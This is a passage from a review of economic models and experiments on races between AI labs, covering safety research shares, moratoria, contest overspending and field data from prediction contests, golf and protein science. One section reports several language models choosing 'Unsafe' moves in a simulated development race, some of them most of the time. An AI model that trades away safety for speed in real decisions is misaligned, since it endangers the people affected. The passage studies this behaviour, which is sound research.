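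The calibration also fails if the dangerous period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because moving quickly then reduces exposure so much that no degree of decisiveness makes labs settle at a 50% research share. If Gan instead keeps decisiveness at its baseline value, labs race through such a short period at maximum speed. Doubling the period's full-speed length to 36 months changes the results little. A common rule then stretches the period to 84 months and cuts the risk from 75% to 4%.

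The effectiveness of safety research is probably the most important input. If the research taught the labs nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. If it worked 25% better than in the baseline, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the risk would only fall to 66%. Racing labs also speed up if every lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The risk then falls to 54%, compared with 4% if they also followed a common rule on speed. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no such rule, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

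### Shared findings, lone restraint and subsidies

Gan finds that open source would slow the labs as much as a common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately, so that none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move all the others forward, so each lab would weigh the whole risk against its own small gain from an earlier arrival. Telling rivals who is ahead does not have this effect, because the leader keeps its lead. Real open-source releases fall short of this ideal because labs publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can also use published findings.

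If only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that binds all three labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. They expect its competitors to slow down too if it can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed. In Gan's model with N labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a losing lab keeps, and otherwise they speed up. Two labs therefore always follow each other's restraint, but with four labs the prize must be more than eight times what a loser keeps. Leading by example is thus more promising when there are few labs.

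Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, computed equilibria for developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that a subsidy to the more productive developer often does more for safety than the same subsidy to a weaker one, though governments may want to help a developer that is behind.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, subsidizing the weaker developer reduces safety most when it brings the rivals level. In the earlier example with public capabilities and enmity of 0.5, a leader 0.3 ahead chose a safety level of 0.6. A subsidy that cuts the lead to 0.1 lowers the safety level to 0.2, because the leader has to give up more safety to stay ahead. A subsidy large enough to put the former laggard 0.5 ahead would make complete safety possible again.

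### Where two firms stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, two firms move at the same speed until they stop for good. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

A firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens to end that profit. For example, suppose the firms share a fixed prize by the logit rule with a sensitivity of 0.2, and the hazard at technology level t is 0.01t. If two firms are level and one stands still, the other's profit grows at a rate of 0.2/2 = 0.1 as it starts to pull ahead. The hazard reaches 0.1 at t = 10.

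If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond 10. A firm that stops at 10 knows that its rival will stop too, because a firm no longer gains by continuing, even when its rival has stopped.

The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival never left the starting point. That firm already has most of the prize, so its profit grows at a rate of only 0.2/(e^(0.2t) + 1), which equals the hazard at about t = 5.2. A more advanced rival would give the firm a stronger reason to continue, so the last firm to stop always goes at least this far. If one firm stopped at 2, the other would continue to about 6.1.

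The frontier therefore stops between about 5.2 and 10. The probability of a disaster along the way is 13% if it stops at the lower limit and 39% if it stops at the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different points below it. Because the prize in this example is fixed, the two firms together gain nothing from this progress, and both would be better off if neither had started. The example leaves out what customers gain.

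In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the upper limit extends to more than two firms. With N firms, the limit in the example becomes 20(N − 1)/N, or 13.3 for three firms and 16 for five. The probability of disaster at the limit rises from 39% with two firms to 59% with three and 72% with five. The factor (N − 1)/N also appears in Polborn's condition for a very large prize, because in both models a firm loses only its profits in a disaster.

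These limits hold only if the danger ends when development ends. If powerful systems remain dangerous after the firms stop, a firm considers only how much one more step would add to the permanent risk. A severe but constant danger then does nothing to stop the race. Raising the danger equally at every level even prolongs the race, because firms that will probably lose everything anyway have less reason to protect their future profits.

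### Late news and doubts about the rival

When a firm stops, its rival may not notice right away. Meanwhile, the rival takes its customers and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a simpler setting, where the hazard is constant and so high that each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did too.

Suppose that progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, that firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and that disaster strikes at a rate of 50% a year while either firm continues. A firm is then worth 3.3 years of current profit if both stop now, 1.7 if both race until disaster, and 1.0 if it stops and its rival never does. Stopping first is worth between 1.0 and 3.3, depending on how soon the rival is likely to notice and stop too. It is better than racing until disaster only if the average delay is less than two and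 a half years. With longer delays, one possible equilibrium is that both firms race until disaster strikes.

With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though a war of attrition may come first. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under some further conditions, that the expected overshoot shrinks in proportion to the delay once detection is fast enough.

Doubt about the rival's character does more damage. Suppose that each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops, and that each believes its rival is rational with probability two-thirds. With the same numbers as before, the results are:

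| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What happens if both firms are in fact rational |
|---|---|
| 24 months | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| 17 months | They always race until disaster |
| 12 months | They may stop at once; the chance that they never stop is at most 44% |
| 6 months | They may stop at once; the chance that they never stop is at most 14% |

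A small improvement in monitoring could do harm between labs that distrust each other, while a large one would help. If each firm learns only after 24 months whether the other has stopped, two rational firms can stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would take too long. At 17 months, waiting is the better choice, so neither stops. At 12 months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make the gamble worthwhile.

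Firms in this model cannot restart after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms pause and resume, while safety research advances at a steady pace. It focuses on equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the current state of technology and safety. When the danger of running ahead of safety research is low, racing is an equilibrium of this kind and keeping to the pace of safety research is not. At intermediate levels of danger both are equilibria, and at high levels racing is not. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but firms that expect each other to race may still do so, even if safety research keeps up almost perfectly with capabilities.

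### When self-interest favours a moratorium

States might also hold back out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose either to race toward superintelligence or to pause and make their work completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for each state. In the worst case for cooperation, a state that loses the race gets nothing.

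The paper's formulas give these outcomes for different values of C when the race is fairly decisive. The last row, which the paper does not cover, applies the same payoffs to two states that know the gap between them but not which is ahead.

| Capability gap | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | Never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
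| 0.2, leader known | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | C above 3.6 |
| 0.2, leader unknown | C below 0.7 | Never | C from 0.7 to 2.0 | C above 2.0 |

When both states know that one leads by 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses. A catastrophe must be very severe to deter it from racing. When neither state knows who is ahead, each has an even chance of winning if both pause, and a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a pause attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* conjectures that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain. In this example, uncertainty about who leads has that effect.

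The paper also finds that a moratorium is easier when technological uncertainty is greater, and interprets that uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in the model one of the two states always wins, so the uncertainty works like luck and makes the race less decisive. When the states have equal capabilities, doubling the uncertainty lowers from 8.9 to 2.2 the cost above which both are certain to pause.

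The pause in this model is also milder than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and gets the full advantage of winning. A moratorium that gave up or postponed that prize would be harder to justify on self-interest alone. The paper predicts that having more competing states would also make a moratorium harder.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that states are coming to see a catastrophe as a greater loss, citing researchers' open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how any government weighs a catastrophe against winning, which the model depends on.

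## Laboratory experiments on contests and on simulated AI races

The models so far assume that each lab chooses the best reply to its rivals. In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than such models predict. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments in which identical players competed for money in a Tullock contest with r = 1. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72%. At the median excess, two players would together spend 86% of the prize instead of 50%. Four players would spend 129% of it and lose money on average, as players did in several of the experiments.

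The excess grows with the number of players. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. For a prize of 100, this means:

| Players | Each spends in equilibrium | Each spent | All spend in equilibrium | All spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 33 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 19 | 30 | 75 | 121 |
| 9 | 10 | 33 | 89 | 293 |

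Each participant spent about a third of the prize, regardless of how many rivals they had. Contest theory predicts that each newcomer makes the others spend less, which keeps total spending below the value of the prize. If AI labs behaved like these participants, each new lab would add its own budget to the total, and the others would not cut back.

### Why people overspend

Confusion is one cause of overspending. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. Players spent 29.3 on average when the limit was 60 and 21.0 when it was 40. Random choices would average 30 and 20, so the limit affected spending about as much as it would if players did not understand the game. Mistakes also cost little. If a player doubles its spending while three rivals stay at the equilibrium, its expected profit on a prize of 100 falls only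 from 6.25 to 2.5.

Many people also enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it, and they tended to spend more than others on real prizes. Some may have paid only because they were confused or because the experimenter seemed to expect it. Enjoyment of winning could explain a 72% excess in spending on its own only if players valued victory at 72 on top of a prize of 100. In another experiment that Sheremeta reviews, by Mago and colleagues, two-thirds of players behaved as if they cared about earning more than their rivals.

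A tendency to overrate small chances explains less of the overspending. It would lead players to spend slightly too much in a contest of 15, but in a contest of two it would lead them to spend 13 each instead of 25, whereas they actually overspend.

The 72% figure would be a poor forecast for AI. AI companies can hire people to do the calculations, so confusion should matter less than in laboratory experiments, though the wish to win, or to beat a particular rival, may not fade in the same way. Spending also comes closer to equilibrium when players divide the prize in proportion to their effort, and closer still when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. AI companies share a market, and in Gan's calibration their research costs rise in this way. In rank-order tournaments, average effort is close to what theory predicts.

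Players who earned their stake spend less than players who received it from the experimenter, which may be relevant to labs that spend investors' money. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that, in the data from the same 30 contests, overspending first rises and then falls as the stake grows relative to the prize.

Letting two contestants communicate greatly reduces spending, because they usually agree to spend almost nothing. This is encouraging for a pause between two AI labs, but participants in the experiments can see afterwards whether the other kept the agreement, and AI labs may not be able to.

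### Choosing whether to enter

In most of these experiments, the organiser put people into the contest, but *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) let them choose. Participants decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a set number of winners. The winners shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With room for four winners, the entrants as a group broke even if nine entered. Rank among the entrants depended either on chance or on skill at a quiz or puzzles, and participants didn't know their rank when they decided.

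More people entered when skill decided the ranking, especially in sessions whose volunteers knew beforehand that skill would matter. Participants predicted the number of entrants fairly well, and many entered expecting the average entrant to lose money but not to lose money themselves. Those who volunteered knowing that skill would matter seem to have overlooked that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good.

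This experiment comes closest to the situation of a newcomer that does not know where it stands in the AI race. In the two-lab example with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 10, the weaker lab entered if it believed it had more than a 7.5% chance of being ahead. An overconfident lab is more likely to believe this, so overconfidence should add to the entry already caused by uncertainty about who is ahead. Once a lab can compare its model with its rivals' products, it is harder for the lab to overestimate its chance.

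How a contest divides its prize also affects entry. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) compared a single prize for the winner with the same prize divided in proportion to each contestant's achievement. The shared prize attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement, because it discouraged weaker contestants less without making stronger ones slacken. An AI market that pays several labs should therefore attract more entrants than one that pays only the winner.

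In *Endogenous Entry in Contests*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) let people choose between a contest and a safe payment. Entry and spending both rose with the prize, as theory predicts. But contestants earned more than the safe payment when the prize was large and less when it was small, whereas in theory free entry should make their earnings equal to the safe payment.

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2017) found that players overspent much less when they did not know how many rivals they had and there was a real chance they had none. This differs from not knowing who leads, and few frontier labs can now think they have no rivals.

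### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Contest experiments measure spending, as did earlier laboratory races. One of these, Zizzo's patent race (2002), gave only limited support to the prediction that effort peaks when rivals are level. To study safety, researchers have used a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In each round, a developer chooses SAFE, which costs extra, or UNSAFE, which is s times as fast. Developers share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. UNSAFE choices raise the probability that the developer loses everything, up to a maximum of p.

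Suppose the final prize is so large that the benefits from each round hardly matter. Two safe developers share the prize, so each gets ½. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p, so per unit of time each gets s(1 − p)/2. Both are better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, being safe pays ¼ on average and being unsafe pays ¾·s(1 − p). Safety then pays better only if

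p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all be better off being safe, but others copy the unsafe ones that succeed. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk even for the group, and above 78%, safety spreads without regulation. If the prize is very far off, the benefits from each round matter most, and safe developers do better across a wider range of risks. Han and colleagues report that these conclusions also hold when a setback hurts everyone in the race.

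The thresholds come from simulated populations that copy successful strategies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people play. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. An Unsafe move took a company forward one and a half steps instead of one.

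Each Unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did. The company that had gone further at the end won 100 points, and a tie gave each 50. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of the setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

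People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and the data did not support it. They added the 10% group later. The difference between that group and the other two was no longer significant in regressions that left out the first round and controlled for earlier moves and personal characteristics. The three groups also took part at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the higher risk may not explain the whole difference.

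The payoffs suggest that a participant could take the risk of a setback seriously and still choose Unsafe some of the time. In a nine-round race between two companies that are always Safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, it wins outright, because the race is fully decisive, like an all-pay auction, and a lead of half a step is enough. Its risk of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum is 90%, so it expects about 99 points.

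### What falling behind did

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round as if the rival had chosen Safe. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

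The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression omits the player's opening move. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

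The result may not reflect fear either. Only winners faced a setback, so a player far behind could collect the extra 1.4 points per round at almost no risk. This incentive matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a weak lab loses little by taking risks because it seldom wins. It applies less well to real labs, since a lab in second place can also cause an accident and suffer from it.

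The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of uncertainty over who is ahead, because everyone could see who was leading. After each round, the screen showed both players' moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Players needed this information to imitate each other. An AI lab, by contrast, may learn of a rival's weaker testing months later or never. Hiding the moves might stop unsafe choices from spreading, or players might assume that their rivals were cutting corners and do the same. An experimenter could test this by running the same race but letting some pairs see only their own progress. If the contest models are right, hiding who leads would make a player who is well behind less desperate.

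Participants also knew the formula for the risk, whereas a lab has to guess how dangerous its methods are and how far away the finish is. The 100-point prize was worth £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. Choices over £2 can show whether people copy a rival, but they are a poor guide to how an executive would weigh a company's survival, or a catastrophe for everyone, against winning.

### Language models in the same race

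In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how language models played the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. People chose it 56% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Google Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

The models also responded differently to risk. For five of them, the study gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each level, shown here next to the figures for people:

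| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 was more extreme than any of these. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Both rates are close to the main evolutionary benchmark for this game, while people's choices were far from the benchmark. It predicts 99% Unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest.

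People differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. When the researchers sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, people appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. All of Opus 5's games and 93% of Sonnet 5's fell into two, both of which began with Safe moves by both players. A model can therefore match the human average without reproducing the range of human behaviour. A simulation that used copies of one model to represent several labs would probably make the labs too similar.

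Describing the company's executive in the prompt as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious also raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking move does not prove that a model understood its position.

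Races with three to five players used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the prompt, so the effect of more rivals cannot be separated from the effects of those changes.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% when leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a risk-taking executive, the pattern reversed, with the model choosing Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% when leading or tied. This reversal may have occurred because Unsafe moves are faster, so players that choose them more often tend to take the lead, even if leading doesn't make them take more risks. The same problem affects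 the human data, in which winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Usually 8 to 12 people form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose research projects and other actions, which they may keep secret to hide their progress, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

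Company teams often talked to governments about safety but gave it low priority themselves and left safety research until late in the game. No team delayed deploying the most advanced kind of AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected.

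Secrecy did not prevent racing, and teams used spying and cyberattacks to find out what others were doing and to steal their work. When all research was public, the companies still almost always raced. In quite a few games, a team that learned it was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, a response that the contest models leave out.

Games went better when states cooperated, or when teams paused before reaching the most advanced systems. These observations suggest possibilities that an experiment with only two choices could not show, and at least some players in 39 of the games worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But the games are weaker evidence of what labs would do than the experiments are. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' moves and co-wrote the study. They filled in reports after only 17 of the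 43 games. Many players came from circles already worried about AI risk, and players lost no money if the game ended in catastrophe.

The game's design also helped produce some of the findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. They did not set out to compare games with public progress against otherwise identical games with hidden progress, so we can't tell from the record how uncertainty about who was ahead changed play. The finding that no team delayed deployment is also hard to interpret, because teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, when waiting would have left them no turn in which to use it.

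## Field data from prediction contests, sport, science and inspections

Outside the laboratory, economists have studied programmers, designers, golfers, biologists and the owners of vehicle inspection stations, who compete for income or reputation. Each setting differs from frontier AI in important ways:

| Setting | What is at stake | Rivals | What rivals see of each other | Who suffers from careless work |
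|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online prediction contests | Prizes of $1,000 to $500,000 | About 900 teams on average | Scores, as they come in | Mainly the contestant |
| Timed programming contests | A public rating, sometimes cash | 15 to 20 | Past ratings and who has submitted | The contestant |
| Professional golf | Prize money | Often more than 100 | Scores | The golfer |
| Solving protein structures | Credit for being first | Often none, sometimes one or more | Very little until release | Other scientists |
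| Vehicle emissions tests | Repair work worth thousands of dollars a year | A few nearby stations | Little about each other's tests | Everyone who breathes the air |
| Frontier AI | Profits and perhaps power | A handful of labs | Released models | Customers, the public, possibly everyone |

### When everyone can see the scores

The daily work of AI labs most resembles the contests on Kaggle, a website where companies post data and offer a prize for the most accurate predictions. In one contest, entrants identified plankton species from images. A public leaderboard shows every team's scores.

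Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, used data from 57 of these contests to estimate that, without the leaderboard, teams would make about 21% fewer submissions and the best score would be 1.7% lower. Most of the lost submissions would come from stronger teams. A team that can't see its rivals' scores stops once its own score seems good enough, so a strong team may stop too early when another team has done better.

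Weaker teams became more likely to quit as they fell further behind, but teams in the top quarter did not. When the best score rose noticeably, most teams made about 4% fewer submissions over the next few days, while those that finished in the top ten made about 5% more. Lemus and Marshall selected the top ten by final rank, so this group tends to include teams that kept working, which may explain part of the contrast.

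In roughly a fifth of contests, showing the scores would lower the best result. Showing scores helps most where strong teams' scores vary widely, because the lead changes often and trailing teams still have a chance. This fits the race models in which no lead lasts and trailing rivals keep spending.

The Kaggle result can be reconciled with the all-pay auction in which hiding the ranking doubled total spending. The rivals' strengths in that auction were fixed, whereas a Kaggle team can make another attempt and overtake the leader. AI labs are probably more like Kaggle teams as long as they can still overtake each other.

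All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so the estimates for contests without one come from a simulation. The simulation holds the set of entrants fixed, which leaves out the laggards who, in theory, would enter only because they don't know how far behind they are.

To check the result without a model, Lemus and Marshall put 220 students into 44 contests of five, each with a $50 gift card as the prize, and hid the leaderboard in half of them. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, and those without about 8. The best scores were also higher with a leaderboard, while participation hardly differed. But students in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback, even on their own submissions, and that alone could account for much of the gap.

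Lemus and Marshall also estimate that in most of the 57 contests the teams' combined costs exceeded the prize, as they did in several laboratory contests. Their cost estimates are probably too high because they multiply the number of submissions by the average cost of all submissions a team might consider, including the expensive ones that teams in the model skip.

Contestants can learn from feedback how to improve as well as where they stand. In *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, Gross (2017) studied 4,294 commercial logo contests. Feedback reduced participation but improved later submissions, and in simulations it increased the number of high-quality ideas on balance. Lemus and Marshall point out that designers in this analysis react to their own past results, not to a changing leaderboard. The study is therefore better evidence about learning what a customer likes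 than about finding out who is ahead.

The effect of a leaderboard may also depend on the form of the contest. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2019) modelled innovation contests with a fixed end date and found that a leaderboard lowers both effort and quality. The results of their laboratory experiment were largely consistent with the model.

Public rankings of AI models resemble a Kaggle leaderboard, but they cover only models that labs have released. If labs respond as Kaggle teams did, the leading labs will work harder when they learn that a rival has a stronger model, while labs with little chance of catching up will give up sooner.

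### A clear favourite

The economist Jennifer Brown used golf to test the discouragement effect, comparing professionals' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, then the dominant player. According to Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse*, Brown found that the other golfers took 0.8 more strokes over four rounds when they faced Woods, and that the effect was strongest among top-ranked players. This is only about 0.3% of a typical score, but such margins decide tournaments, and Brown calculated that the effect earned Woods an extra $6 million.

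An early abstract of the study, quoted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, reports that less skilled players' scores did not change. Brown also found no sign that riskier play caused the worse scores. Weak labs do take risks in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but the comparison with golf is limited because a golfer's risky play endangers only the golfer's own score.

Woods chose which tournaments to play, so his absence was not random. If he preferred difficult courses, everyone's scores would be worse in the events he entered even if his presence had no effect. Goff, in *Tiger in the House*, objected that Brown had not measured course difficulty finely enough. But Brown also found that the effect grew during Woods's winning streaks and disappeared during his slumps, which course difficulty alone does not easily explain.

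Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's near-random pairing of players and found no evidence that golfers played worse when paired with Woods. This is evidence against the idea that playing alongside Woods intimidates golfers. It is weaker evidence against discouragement, because golfers in the other groups also have to beat Woods to win the tournament.

Golfers have already entered when a tournament starts, and a discouraged player still has to complete the round. But a lab that falls far behind can cancel a data centre or stop training frontier models. In the contest models, a known leader has its largest effect on whether rivals enter or stay, so a small effect in golf does not imply a small one in AI.

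### More rivals

TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, gives contestants 75 minutes to solve three problems. It splits them into virtual rooms, and each person competes mainly with the others in the same room. Rooms usually hold 15 to 20 people, depending on how the entrants divide and how many fail to turn up. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) compared rooms of different sizes that worked on the same problem. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting each problem in each room as one contest.

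Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, so going from 15 people to 20 would lower it by about 23 points, or 8%. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, the same change cuts each player's spending by 24%. Points measure results rather than effort, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but both suggest less effort per person. In laboratory contests run by Lim and colleagues, however, extra rivals hardly changed what each player spent.

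The best score in the room depended on the type of problem. TopCoder records which kinds of knowledge each problem requires. About half of the problems need only one kind and have a standard method of solution. Problems that combine several kinds are less predictable. In one of these, which combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics, 338 people opened the problem and only 47 solved it. The estimated effects of one more rival are:

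| Problem | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| Needs one kind of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Needs several kinds | −2.3 | +2.2 |

When nobody knows which approach will work, additional contestants try more approaches, and one of them may do exceptionally well. The difference between the two types of problem is statistically significant, but the published standard errors suggest that the 2.2-point rise is not significant by itself. The evidence that uncertainty offsets the harm from extra rivals is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra rivals improve the best result.

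Strong and weak contestants may also respond differently to competition. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examined 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) found that more competition in logo contests led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but heavy competition made them stop investing altogether.

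AI research is uncertain enough that another lab might improve the best system even if it made the existing labs try a little less. That would be bad if the greatest danger comes from the first system to pass some level of capability. This extrapolates a long way from programming contests, though. Boudreau and colleagues found a similar fall in average scores when they included contests with fewer than 15 or more than 20 people, but adding a sixteenth programmer to a 75-minute contest changes much less than adding a fourth lab to a race that lasts years.

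### Rushing to be first

Biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins to understand diseases and design drugs, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The Protein Data Bank, a public repository, scores each structure on how precise it is and how well it fits the experimental data. Researchers can therefore measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance of the protein.

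Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, analysed 20,434 structures from the repository. They used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 60% more likely to attract a race. Teams finished work on them more than two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

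Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of the molecules. The results changed little. They also looked at federally funded groups whose mission was to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as the importance of the protein rose. This supports racing as the cause, if difficulty affects both kinds of team in the same way.

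Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. Survey answers may differ from actual behavior, but these are consistent with the data on proteins.

These scientists kept most of the reward when they came second. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. Rivals may therefore cut corners even when losing the race means losing only part of the reward, so an AI market that supports several profitable labs would not necessarily remove the pressure to rush.

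Scientists in protein research are also often unsure who is ahead. In Hill and Stein's model, they may not know whether they have a rival, and they don't know when a rival started or how much progress it has made. Each scientist weighs the benefit of more work against the risk that someone else will publish first. The quality of the work falls when a rival is more likely, when the winner gets a larger share of the credit, or when rivals tend to start at about the same time.

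The protein scientists thus rushed even though they didn't know who was ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' result that ignorance can make a race safer could still hold, because the data include no comparable scientists who knew the standings and so can't show whether secrecy reduced or increased the rushing.

Poor structures mainly harm the scientists who later rely on them. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but they generally had to run a new experiment. Assuming a typical structure costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971. An accident with a powerful AI system, by contrast, might do damage that no one can repair.

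Researchers have also studied car racing, because crashes are a visible result of risk-taking. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) examined how drivers' risk-taking in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, varied with their ranking. Boudreau and colleagues note that nothing outside the drivers' control changed the competition they faced. A driver's ranking partly results from earlier risks, so it is hard to tell whether close rivals cause risky driving or risky drivers end up among close rivals. A crash also mostly hurts the driver who took the risk and those nearby, unlike a disaster that ruins every lab.

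### Pleasing the customer

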